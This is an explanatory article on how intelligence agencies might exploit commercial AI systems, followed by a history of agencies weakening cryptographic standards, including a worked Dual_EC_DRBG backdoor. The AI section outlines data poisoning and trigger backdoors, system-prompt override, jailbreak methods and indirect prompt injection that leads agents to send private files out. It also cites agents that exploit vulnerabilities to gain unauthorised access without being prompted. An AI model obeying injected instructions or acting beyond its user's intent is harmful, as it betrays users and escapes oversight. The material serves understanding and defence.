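# Intelligence agencies and vulnerabilities in commercial AI systems

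## What does it mean to exploit a commercial AI system?

Intelligence agencies exploit a commercial product when they use a flaw in it to gain information, access or control that its owner did not mean to give them. For decades these products were mostly telephone networks, operating systems and encryption software. AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents are now plausible targets too. Hundreds of millions of people type private and professional information into them, companies connect them to email and databases, and governments use some of the same models. An agency that exploited such a system might read what users write, steer the answers they get, hijack the tools the system controls, copy the model or shut the system down.

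### Two missions, one flaw

Much of the public record concerns two agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Both gather intelligence and protect their own side's systems. The NSA's recruitment page, *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, calls these jobs signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from the electronic signals and systems that foreign targets use, and cybersecurity, meaning the defence of US national security systems. Under British law, GCHQ may monitor and interfere with communications and the equipment that carries them, and it advises the government and others on cryptography and protecting information. Its defensive arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

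These jobs used to conflict much less. Buchanan illustrates this in *Nobody But Us*, a 2017 essay for the Hoover Institution, with two cipher machines from the Second World War. Germany used Enigma and the United States used SIGABA, so the Allies could attack Enigma without endangering American messages. Today both sides buy the same technology. If a foreign military and much of the US government both run Windows, a flaw that the NSA leaves open to spy on that military is also open to anyone who wants to spy on Washington.

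The combination can look odd from outside, as Google's experience shows. After intruders broke into its systems, the company asked the NSA for help and drew heavy criticism for it. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) defends the decision, arguing that no other government agency had the expertise. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later indicated that the NSA had also been collecting traffic between Google's data centres.

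*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes AI companies adapting commercial foundation models (general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT) for military use, and argues that this gives adversaries new ways into military systems. If so, an agency that keeps quiet about a flaw in a popular model may be leaving the same flaw in its own country's defences, as it might with a flaw in Windows.

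People inside the agencies disagree about how closely to join the two missions. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued for keeping the defenders inside GCHQ. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he reasoned that the rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for vulnerabilities anyway, and that a separate NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in how they were handled. The NSA tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations about a decade ago, and many current and former officials consider that effort a failure, according to Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. In September 2026, Matishak's unnamed sources described a new plan for five centres, including separate ones for cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

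### Vulnerabilities, exploits and backdoors

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that uses one. A zero-day is a vulnerability its maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists, and even a careful user with fully updated software has little defence. The flaw need not be in software: NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* also covers hardware and firmware. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.)

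An agency that holds a zero-day can write an exploit for it or tell the maker. The NCSC acknowledged in 2018 that GCHQ does not disclose every vulnerability it finds. GCHQ's test for keeping one secret is "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the office of the commissioner who oversees these decisions. The United States makes the same choice through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). A disclosed flaw can still be useful because, as Buchanan points out, some targets never install the fix. A company that hosts a chatbot can repair it for every user at once by changing its own servers, but it cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

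A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden behaviour, that somebody put there on purpose. NIST's glossary defines it as "an undocumented way of gaining access", which leaves out the purpose. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes a more precise definition from a US government commission, "an intentionally designed vulnerability". A backdoor differs from an accidental bug only in intent. The two can be identical in the code, and a competent saboteur would want them to be, which is one reason accusations are so hard to settle.

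Lawful access differs from both because a legislature creates the power in public. Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, as passed, provided for intercepting communications and acquiring the means to decrypt protected data. It also set up commissioners for oversight and a tribunal for complaints. Individual orders under such a law may still be secret, but the company that receives one knows about it, and citizens can read the law and argue for its repeal.

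These definitions fit AI models a little awkwardly. A conventional bug is usually in a specific piece of code, and the software's maker tends to patch it once they know about it. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so there may be no line of code to correct. A developer can know that a kind of attack works and still have no complete fix, so whether the maker knows about a vulnerability matters less for a model than for Windows.

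### Nobody but us

Agencies that want to attack and defend the same technology need some rule for deciding which flaws are safe to keep. The United States has used NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", which is the judgement that a flaw can be kept because no rival could find or use it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that nobody could use without "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement". Hayden thought the NSA had no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw patched.

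Buchanan describes a possible real case involving Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key using a large prime number. Many systems reuse the same few primes. By one estimate, several hundred million dollars would buy a supercomputer able to crack one such prime a year, and cracking the first would expose two-thirds of virtual private networks. It is not publicly known whether the NSA did this, though two of the researchers who studied the weakness thought it was the best explanation of the agency's known decryption abilities.

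Computing power is one source of such an advantage. Others are geography, since major internet cables cross US territory, and commerce, since American companies hold much of the world's data. The doctrine's weak point is that it depends on guessing what other countries can do, and their abilities are also secret. Buchanan already thought in 2017 that the NOBUS era was ending.

The guess that no rival can exploit a flaw looks especially risky for some flaws in AI models. NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that certain attack strings found on openly downloadable models also work on closed commercial ones. A rival could therefore find such an attack with modest means and no special access. A planted backdoor that responds only to a particular input, called a trigger, would come closer to NOBUS ("nobody but us") as long as the trigger stayed secret.

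### The parts of a deployed AI system

The NSA's centre for defending AI is called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, following the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). It defines its task as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Which of these an attacker can cause depends on which part of the system has the flaw.

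Developers train models on text from many sources, including web pages that strangers control. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content, as NIST describes. Placing chosen examples in the training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor or make a coding assistant suggest insecure code. This would let an agency steer the model's output, and perhaps later break into software that people had built with the assistant. Models also memorise some of their training data, and attackers can sometimes extract names, addresses and phone numbers, although a model may attach them to the wrong person.

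**Weights.** An attacker who copies a model's weights can run the model and rehearse attacks on it without the developer seeing. Researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Altering the weights can change the behaviour of every product built on them.

An agency that wanted the actual model would probably still have to get access to the file containing its weights. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that guarding weights is futile because attackers can already extract a model's parameters through ordinary queries. That seems too strong, since they define model extraction as training a new model on the old one's outputs, which yields an imitation. NIST cites research which found that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general.

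A **system prompt** is a block of plain-language instructions that the company places ahead of the user's text. The model receives both through the same channel, so a user's text can override the company's instructions or get the model to reveal them. NIST compares the weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. An agency that read a system prompt would learn how the product works, which is useful but limited. Rewriting the stored prompt on the company's servers would be far more useful, because the agency could slant the answers every user receives without retraining the model.

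**Safety filters.** Companies train models to refuse some requests, and many also run software that screens inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these restrictions. Known methods include role-play, translation into a less common language, and encoding the request in a form the model can read but its safety training doesn't cover. A reliable jailbreak would let an agency use a company's model for work the company forbids. Screening software also handles users' messages, so a flaw in it could let an agency read them or block so many that the service became useless.

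The **serving software** consists of ordinary programs that receive each message, pass it to the model, return the reply and often store the history. These programs have the usual bugs, including bugs in third-party components. They may well be the best place to collect intelligence. Encryption protects a message on its way to the company, but the model has to process the words, so they are normally readable once they arrive. An intruder here could collect conversations in bulk without touching the model, and could also disable the system.

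The chips that run an AI model can leak information about it. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the device running them, and have used Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs neighbouring cells in computer memory, to help extract somewhat larger ones. These networks were tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, and the experiments don't show whether anyone could steal a very large model this way.

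An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web search or an email program. It works in a loop in which the model chooses a tool, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. In a method called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The agent may then follow those instructions with the user's permissions, for instance by sending private files to an outside address. An intelligence agency using this method would only need to put text where the target's agent was likely to read it, without breaking into the AI company or the target's computer.

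### Five routes to a flaw

Agencies can find a flaw, buy one, plant one, compel the company to give them access, or shape a standard the product relies on.

Finding flaws takes research and sometimes luck. Buchanan writes that US intelligence has intercepted the crash reports that Windows computers send over the internet, hoping a failure would point to an exploitable flaw. The NSA has also bought zero-days from vendors under a secret programme. Zero-days can be powerful in combination. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used at least five. Finding flaws in an AI model may require only an account and many queries, or a downloadable model to experiment on.

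The evidence for planting vulnerabilities comes from the NSA itself. A leaked NSA budget document, posted in 2014, includes funding to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and into the IT systems, networks and devices that targets use. Route Fifty's *The NSA wants to be your backdoor man* (2013) quotes a related passage about engaging US and foreign companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" their product designs. These passages are strong evidence of intent and funding, but they do not identify the products in which the agency succeeded, and they predate today's chatbots by years.

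A government can compel a company within its jurisdiction to hand over stored data, without needing any technical flaw. For an AI company, that data may include users' conversations. Compulsion works best for a country whose companies have users around the world, which is why Buchanan counts legal demands among America's NOBUS advantages.

Standards offer wider reach, because one specification can end up in thousands of products. The NSA does much of its standards work openly. The page of its *Center for Cybersecurity Standards* describes work with the Internet Engineering Task Force and other bodies on matters such as secure software updates. However, the same budget document that mentions inserting vulnerabilities also mentions influencing standards, and the NSA was the sole editor of the specification for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in which it placed a backdoor. An agency's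 presence on a standards committee is therefore weak evidence of its intent, because its defensive mission also gives it a good reason to be there.

### AI as a tool and AI as a target

News reports often confuse two activities that have little in common technically. In one, an agency uses an AI model as a tool to find flaws in other software, such as a browser or an operating system, and the model may be working exactly as its maker intended. Reports that the NSA uses Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, are about access to such a tool. In the other, the agency attacks the AI system's own weights, servers or agents. Evidence that an agency has a powerful model does not show that it has compromised that model or can read other customers' conversations.

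AI can be both the tool and the target of an attack. NIST describes automated attacks in which one model writes jailbreaks for another while a third judges whether they worked. An attacker who hijacks an agent can also use it to reach other systems. An agent may even break into a system with no attacker involved. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued guidance on "control incidents", in which agents act outside their user's intent, including by discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities to gain unauthorised access. An investigator who finds an AI agent where it should not be would have to work out whether somebody sent it, somebody hijacked it, or it went there unprompted.

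## Have agencies weakened encryption products and standards before?

Yes, though they have also strengthened some. The quality of the evidence varies. In some cases an agency described what it did in its own internal history, while in one the main evidence is a mathematical oddity that almost certainly didn't arise by chance.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the US government had no public standard for encrypting unclassified data, so the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for proposals. IBM offered a cipher, and the Bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The cipher became the basis for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which took effect in 1977 and remained in use at banks for decades.

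DES scrambles data in 16 rounds, each using eight small tables called S-boxes to replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The rest of the cipher is simple enough to undo with linear algebra, so the strength of DES depends heavily on the numbers in those tables. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the numbers, and many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the outputs differ. Some output differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use those statistics to work out parts of the key. The method worked well on several other ciphers, but DES was surprisingly resistant. The best version of the attack needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, and even small changes to DES's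 tables made the cipher much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and chose the cipher's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

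In *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, a declassified NSA history, Thomas Johnson wrote that the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher's tables but also tried to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made the cipher easier to break. They compromised on 56. Coppersmith gives IBM more credit for the tables than Johnson does, so it is a little unclear how much the NSA improved them.

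Removing one bit from a key halves the work of trying every possible key, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to find than a 64-bit one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. The NSA could afford that and hardly anyone else could, which is an early form of the NOBUS ("nobody but us") idea. That advantage had ended by 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

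The NSA also improved a later standard without saying what was wrong with it. In 1993 NIST published SHA, an NSA design for computing short fingerprints of files. Two years later the NSA had it replaced with SHA-1, which added a single rotation of bits, and said only that the change corrected a flaw. In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original SHA that did not work on SHA-1.

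### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, including those of Iran, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

The company sold rigged machines to most customers and secure ones to a few friendly governments. The weaknesses had to be hard for the customers' own experts to find. Before the purchase, the NSA had designed the inner workings of one electronic model from 1967. Its output looked like an endless random stream, but it repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern.

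Most of the staff did not know any of this, which caused trouble for the owners. In 1977 the firm dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Frutiger had been to Damascus to deal with complaints about the machines and had apparently fixed them.

Suspicions about Crypto AG were public long before they were confirmed. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, and the *Baltimore Sun* described NSA involvement in 1995. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported the story, drawing on a leaked CIA history and a BND oral history. US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later that year found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993.

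This is the best-documented case of an agency weakening a commercial product. The operation lasted about half a century, but it had one large gap in coverage because the Soviet Union and China never trusted the company and did not buy its machines.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that telephone makers use the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with an NSA cipher called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could ask for both halves to decrypt calls. This was closer to lawful access than to a backdoor, because the arrangement was public.

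Many people objected, and foreign customers had no obvious reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. The design also had a flaw. Each call carried a data field that let investigators recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, was supposed to stop users from faking the field. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could try random fields until one passed, which took under an hour. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators could not use the field to recover the key.

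By 1996 the administration had given up on the chip, though it kept lobbying for software that stored spare keys. It also generally limited exports of mass-market encryption to 40-bit keys unless the product had such a spare key. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, seems to have been sound. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but not on the full cipher.

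### GEA-1

GEA-1, a cipher for the second-generation mobile data service GPRS, also provided only 40-bit security. A committee at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, designed it in the late 1990s and kept the design secret. Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the design from an unnamed source and published their analysis in 2021 as *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

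GEA-1 uses a 64-bit key to fill three shift registers, of 31, 32 and 33 bits, and combines their outputs into the stream of bits that encrypts the data. The first and third registers hold 64 bits in total, so they should have 2^64 possible starting states. Beierle and colleagues found that the filling step could produce only 2^40 of them.

That makes the cipher easy to attack in two parts. The attacker first makes a table of every possible output of the middle register, which takes about 45 gigabytes. They then try the 2^40 joint states of the other two registers until one fits the table and a short stretch of known traffic. Trying every 64-bit key would take roughly 17 million times as much work.

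The weakness seems unlikely to be an accident. Each register looks ordinary by itself, and the problem appears only when the same key fills the first and third. The researchers generated random registers of the same kind and never came close to such a bad combination. Beierle compared the odds to getting all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, or about one in 200 trillion. The resulting key strength also matches a common export limit of the time.

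ETSI then largely conceded the point, telling the news site Motherboard that export regulations had limited GEA-1's strength. Neither the technical finding nor ETSI's partial admission that the weakness was deliberate shows that an intelligence agency asked for it, so any claim that one did is an inference. Users had no way of knowing that their 64-bit key provided only 40 bits of security. The researchers still found GEA-1 in recent smartphones, years after the standards required manufacturers to remove it.

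### BULLRUN

In September 2013 the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica used documents from Edward Snowden to report on BULLRUN, an NSA programme for defeating encryption. GCHQ had a counterpart called Edgehill. BULLRUN's classification guide listed methods including hacking, intercepting equipment, relationships with companies and advanced mathematics.

The programme worked at least some of the time. In a 2010 presentation, GCHQ staff described "vast amounts of encrypted Internet data" as newly exploitable. By 2006 the NSA had accessed the communications of three foreign airlines and a foreign government's nuclear department by cracking their virtual private networks (VPNs). By 2010 Edgehill was decrypting VPN traffic for 30 targets, with a goal of adding 300 more.

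One aim listed in the leaked budget document is to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies", which let strangers' computers agree on a secret key. The budget was for a project meant to make systems exploitable, although "influence" on its own could also describe ordinary defensive work. According to the document, the systems' security would remain intact "to the consumer and other adversaries".

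The leaks are much weaker evidence about any particular standard. Snowden's files did not include the technical details of the codebreaking, and the newspapers withheld some of what they had at the request of US officials. Reporters could tie only one standard to the programme, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Simon and Speck

The revelations soon made it harder for the NSA to get two of its ciphers adopted by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The agency had published the ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013 for small devices with little computing power. Delegates from several allied countries resisted adopting them. The NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, but in 2018 ISO declined to add the ciphers to its general standard for small devices. Later that year, ISO included them in a narrower standard for radio tags.

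Nobody had found a backdoor in the two NSA-developed ciphers that ISO rejected. Techdirt's *NSA-Developed Crypto Technology No Longer Trusted For Use In Global Standards* reports that Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them. It calls this a feeble reason and notes that academics had partly succeeded in finding weaknesses. Partial attacks are normal for a serious cipher, so they are weak evidence against these two. Mitchell also acknowledged that the Dual_EC affair had badly damaged trust in US government delegates. This distrust probably mattered more than the mathematics, and ISO may well have turned down two good ciphers.

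### Telling help from sabotage

It would have been hard to tell at the time whether an agency had strengthened or weakened these designs. DES's unexplained tables looked suspicious but turned out to be good, while the weakness in GEA-1 was hidden in registers that looked ordinary. Unexplained numbers from an agency are a reason to ask questions, but they don't show what the agency did. With DES it both strengthened and weakened the design, and its motives were consistent. The strong tables kept out clever attackers with little money, but the short key let in an attacker with a very large budget.

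Secrecy helped the weak designs survive. GEA-1 existed for more than 20 years before outsiders published an analysis of it. Crypto AG's customers could inspect their machines but could not discuss them with academic cryptographers. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude any successful operation that nobody leaked.

NIST responded by choosing ciphers in public. It picked AES, the replacement for DES, through an international competition that two Belgians won. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe NIST's relationship with the NSA as complicated and ask why NIST nonetheless remains a successful international supplier of strong cryptography. Public competitions are probably a large part of the reason, but they can't settle every argument about the NSA, as the current one shows.

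### The post-quantum dispute

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic, including RSA and elliptic curves. Spies can record traffic now and decrypt it when such a machine exists. After another open competition, NIST standardised a replacement called ML-KEM in August 2024.

When a browser connects to a website with ML-KEM, it generates a pair of keys and sends the public one. The server uses that key to produce a shared secret and an encrypted copy of it, then sends the copy back. The browser recovers the secret with its private key. To learn the secret, an eavesdropper would have to solve a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

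A hybrid key exchange runs the post-quantum algorithm ML-KEM alongside an older elliptic-curve exchange and combines their two secrets, so an attacker has to break both. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS protocol that secures web traffic, already has a hybrid specification on its standards track, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026). The dispute is over whether the IETF should also publish a specification for ML-KEM alone.

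The NSA prefers ML-KEM alone, rather than a hybrid with an older algorithm, for US national security systems. In its guidance on CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for those systems, the agency expresses confidence in ML-KEM and argues that hybrids make products more complex to build, test and connect. A hybrid also requires a second migration later to remove the older algorithm. Britain's NCSC has raised similar concerns.

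The best-known critic is Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed the elliptic curve in the most widely used hybrid. He accuses the NSA of "spending money to promote a market for weakened cryptography" while protecting its own important data better (Slashdot, *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2025). He compares this to the NSA's earlier support for short keys and Dual_EC. In a formal appeal, Bernstein (2025) also alleged conflicts of interest among IETF officials and said one of them had refused to consider the substance of his complaint.

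A separate, technical reason to use hybrids is that ML-KEM is fairly new, and new cryptography sometimes fails badly. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's process, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real connections, but in a hybrid, so the older algorithm still protected that traffic.

This kind of insurance adds little overhead. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026) puts the overhead of a hybrid at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. The middle-sized version of ML-KEM already sends a 1,184-byte key, according to the draft specification *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), so the elliptic curve adds under 3 percent to it. The extra code and testing are a more serious burden, and the NSA stresses this burden.

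Defenders of the draft think the accusation of sabotage makes no sense. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, pointed out in the online discussion *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025) that the NSA requires ML-KEM for its own top-secret information. He also argued that the algorithm has no room for a NOBUS backdoor, because each new key comes with a freshly generated random lattice instead of relying on large unexplained constants. Salz (2025) added in *NSA up to their old tricks* that ML-KEM, unlike Dual_EC, came out of an open global competition.

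These replies make a convincing case against a planted backdoor. They don't fully answer Bernstein, because the NSA's programme for protecting classified data with commercial products generally uses two independent layers of encryption, so the agency can require ML-KEM without relying on it alone. The NSA might also know of a secret attack on lattice-based encryption, as it knew about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. But it would then be putting American secrets at risk if a rival found the same attack, and there is no evidence that it is taking that risk.

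Some supporters of publication argue more modestly that the draft only gives a stable description of how to use ML-KEM alone, for people who have chosen to (Dukhovni, 2026, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*). Bodies that write standards for mobile networks and Wi-Fi wanted such a reference. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer who opposed the draft, expected readers to take any IETF publication as an endorsement, whatever its label.

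The IETF took three formal rounds of comment to reach a decision. After the first, in late 2025, the working group's chairs wrote in the thread *WG Last Call* (2025) that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is". They declared rough consensus in July 2026, after the third. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with proven expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to release further analysis.

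Ivezic, a consultant who advises companies on quantum threats, thinks the decision was defensible but objects to how the standards body counted support for it. That seems right. Given the NSA's record, critics have a fair complaint when a standards body won't explain how it judged consensus, even if nothing improper happened.

By early November 2026 the draft had passed the IETF's approval stage and was waiting for an editor. It will be an informational document. The official registry will mark ML-KEM alone as "N", meaning that the IETF has made no statement about its suitability, while the main hybrid has a "Y", for recommended. Connolly's draft also warns that a server with a bad random-number generator could leak information through ML-KEM, because the browser recovers the exact random value that the server used. This warning follows from the Dual_EC affair.

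The older half of the hybrids then came into doubt. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It believes adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt once AI breakthroughs mature (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

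The agencies did not name the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected unconfirmed reports that the problem is an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. NIST said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards. If the reports are right and the attack extends to the curve in the main hybrid, that hybrid may offer little more protection than ML-KEM alone, though it would not offer less. A sudden mathematical advance can undermine even an algorithm that experts have trusted for decades.

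## How did the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor work, and how did it come to light?

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006. It uses two fixed points on a curve, and anyone who knows a particular number linking those points can predict its output. Researchers pointed this out in 2007. Leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planned this weakness. By then, companies had built the generator into dozens of products.

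### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

An encryption key is usually a random number known only to the two parties in a conversation. A spy who can guess it can read the conversation, however strong the cipher is. Computers have few sources of real randomness, so they collect a little from unpredictable physical events and stretch it with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time a program needs random bits, the generator computes an output from the state and then updates the state. Both steps follow fixed rules, so anyone who learns the state can compute later outputs.

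Some outputs are public by design. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first exchange random values that any eavesdropper can read. The server may then use the same generator to produce its secret key, so it is essential that nobody can work out the generator's state from an output.

### The mathematics of the backdoor

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Cryptographers work modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. A simple rule adds two points on the curve to give another, and 3Q means Q + Q + Q. A computer can calculate sQ from a whole number s and a point Q almost instantly, even when s has 77 digits. Finding s from Q and sQ is called the discrete logarithm problem, and for large curves nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer.

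Dual EC has two public points, P and Q, and a secret state s. To produce an output, it computes sQ and releases its x-coordinate. It then computes sP and keeps its x-coordinate as the next state.

Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. They see an output, which is the x-coordinate of sQ, and use the curve's equation to find the matching y-coordinate. They now have the point sQ, though they still don't know s. Multiplying that point by d gives

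d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker has got around the discrete logarithm problem without solving it.

The whole attack can be shown on a small curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1), d = 3 and P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the generator starts in state 2, it computes 2Q = (6, 3) and outputs 6. It then computes 2P = (16, 13), so its next state is 16. From that state it computes 16Q = (10, 11) and outputs 10.

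The observer sees only the 6. Putting x = 6 into the equation gives y² = 230, which leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 17, so y is either 3 or 14. Three times (6, 3) is (16, 13), and three times (6, 14) is (16, 4). Both results have the x-coordinate 16, which is the next state, so the observer doesn't need to know which point was the right one. The observer can now compute 16Q and predict the next output, 10. On this curve anyone could find d by trying 1, 2 and 3, but the real curve has about 2^256 possibilities.

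The real generator also drops the top 16 bits of each x-coordinate and outputs the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes. The attacker has to try all 65,536 values of the missing bits. About half of them don't correspond to any point on the curve, and each of the rest gives one candidate for the next state. The attacker then checks the candidates against a little more output. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (2007), Shumow and Ferguson tested this with their own Q, whose secret number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

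Adam Young and Moti Yung had described attacks of this type in 1997 and called them kleptography. In such an attack, the designer hides a public-key system inside another cryptographic algorithm. In Dual EC, Q works like a public key and d like the private key, so someone who takes the software apart will find Q but cannot work out d. GEA-1 lacked this protection, so anyone who obtained its design could break it. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI models, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) cites Dual EC as a reminder of how a capable attacker might tamper with random numbers.

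### Attacking real connections

In April 2014, researchers posted a demonstration that the attack worked in practice. They replaced the points in several software libraries with points whose d they knew, and then attacked TLS connections. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, who took part in the work, summarise it in *Dual EC* (2015). In May 2014, Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, nevertheless said that none of the critics had generated their own points and shown that the attack worked in real life.

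In tests with 16 processors, the attack broke a connection that used one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in under three seconds. Another version took up to 64 minutes. Microsoft's library took one to three hours, depending on how many connections the attacker could see. The slower attacks took longer mainly because TLS often reveals only 28 bytes of random output in a row, so the attacker has to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16. An eavesdropper can also record traffic and run the attack later.

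The OpenSSL library had passed government certification, but it turned out to have a bug that made Dual EC fail its own start-up test, so probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in OpenSSL.

Two changes would have made the attack easier, and one of them got into the standard. The 2006 version of Dual EC let programs mix extra input into the state before each request, which often kept an attacker from working out the next state from an output. In March 2007 NIST added one more update of the state at the end of each request, officially to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. The change also restored the backdoor. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster fix would have given the same protection.

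The other change was Extended Random, a 2008 proposal to make TLS send longer random values. Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, an outside consultant, wrote it, and the US Defense Department requested and funded the work. It would have reduced the computation needed for the attack by a factor of about 65,000. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a phrase the proposal did not define. Extended Random never became a standard, though BSAFE offered it as an option. The proposal doesn't show that Salter or Rescorla knew of a plan to exploit the backdoor, though it is easy to suspect one.

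### How Dual EC became a standard

NIST and the NSA wrote the standard together, at first in a banking-standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The NSA supplied Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Its supporters justified the slowness by saying that its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem.

In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees named as authors, emailed committee member Don Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". That private key amounts to d. Generating Q another way would have made it very hard for anyone to know such a key, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he had missed the significance of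 Johnson's reply.

Others on the committee saw the backdoor. In January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a provisional patent application that explained the backdoor, how to use it and how to prevent it. The US Patent Office sent the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review, and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the backdoor by April 2005 at the latest. A full description was online from July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed it until 2013.

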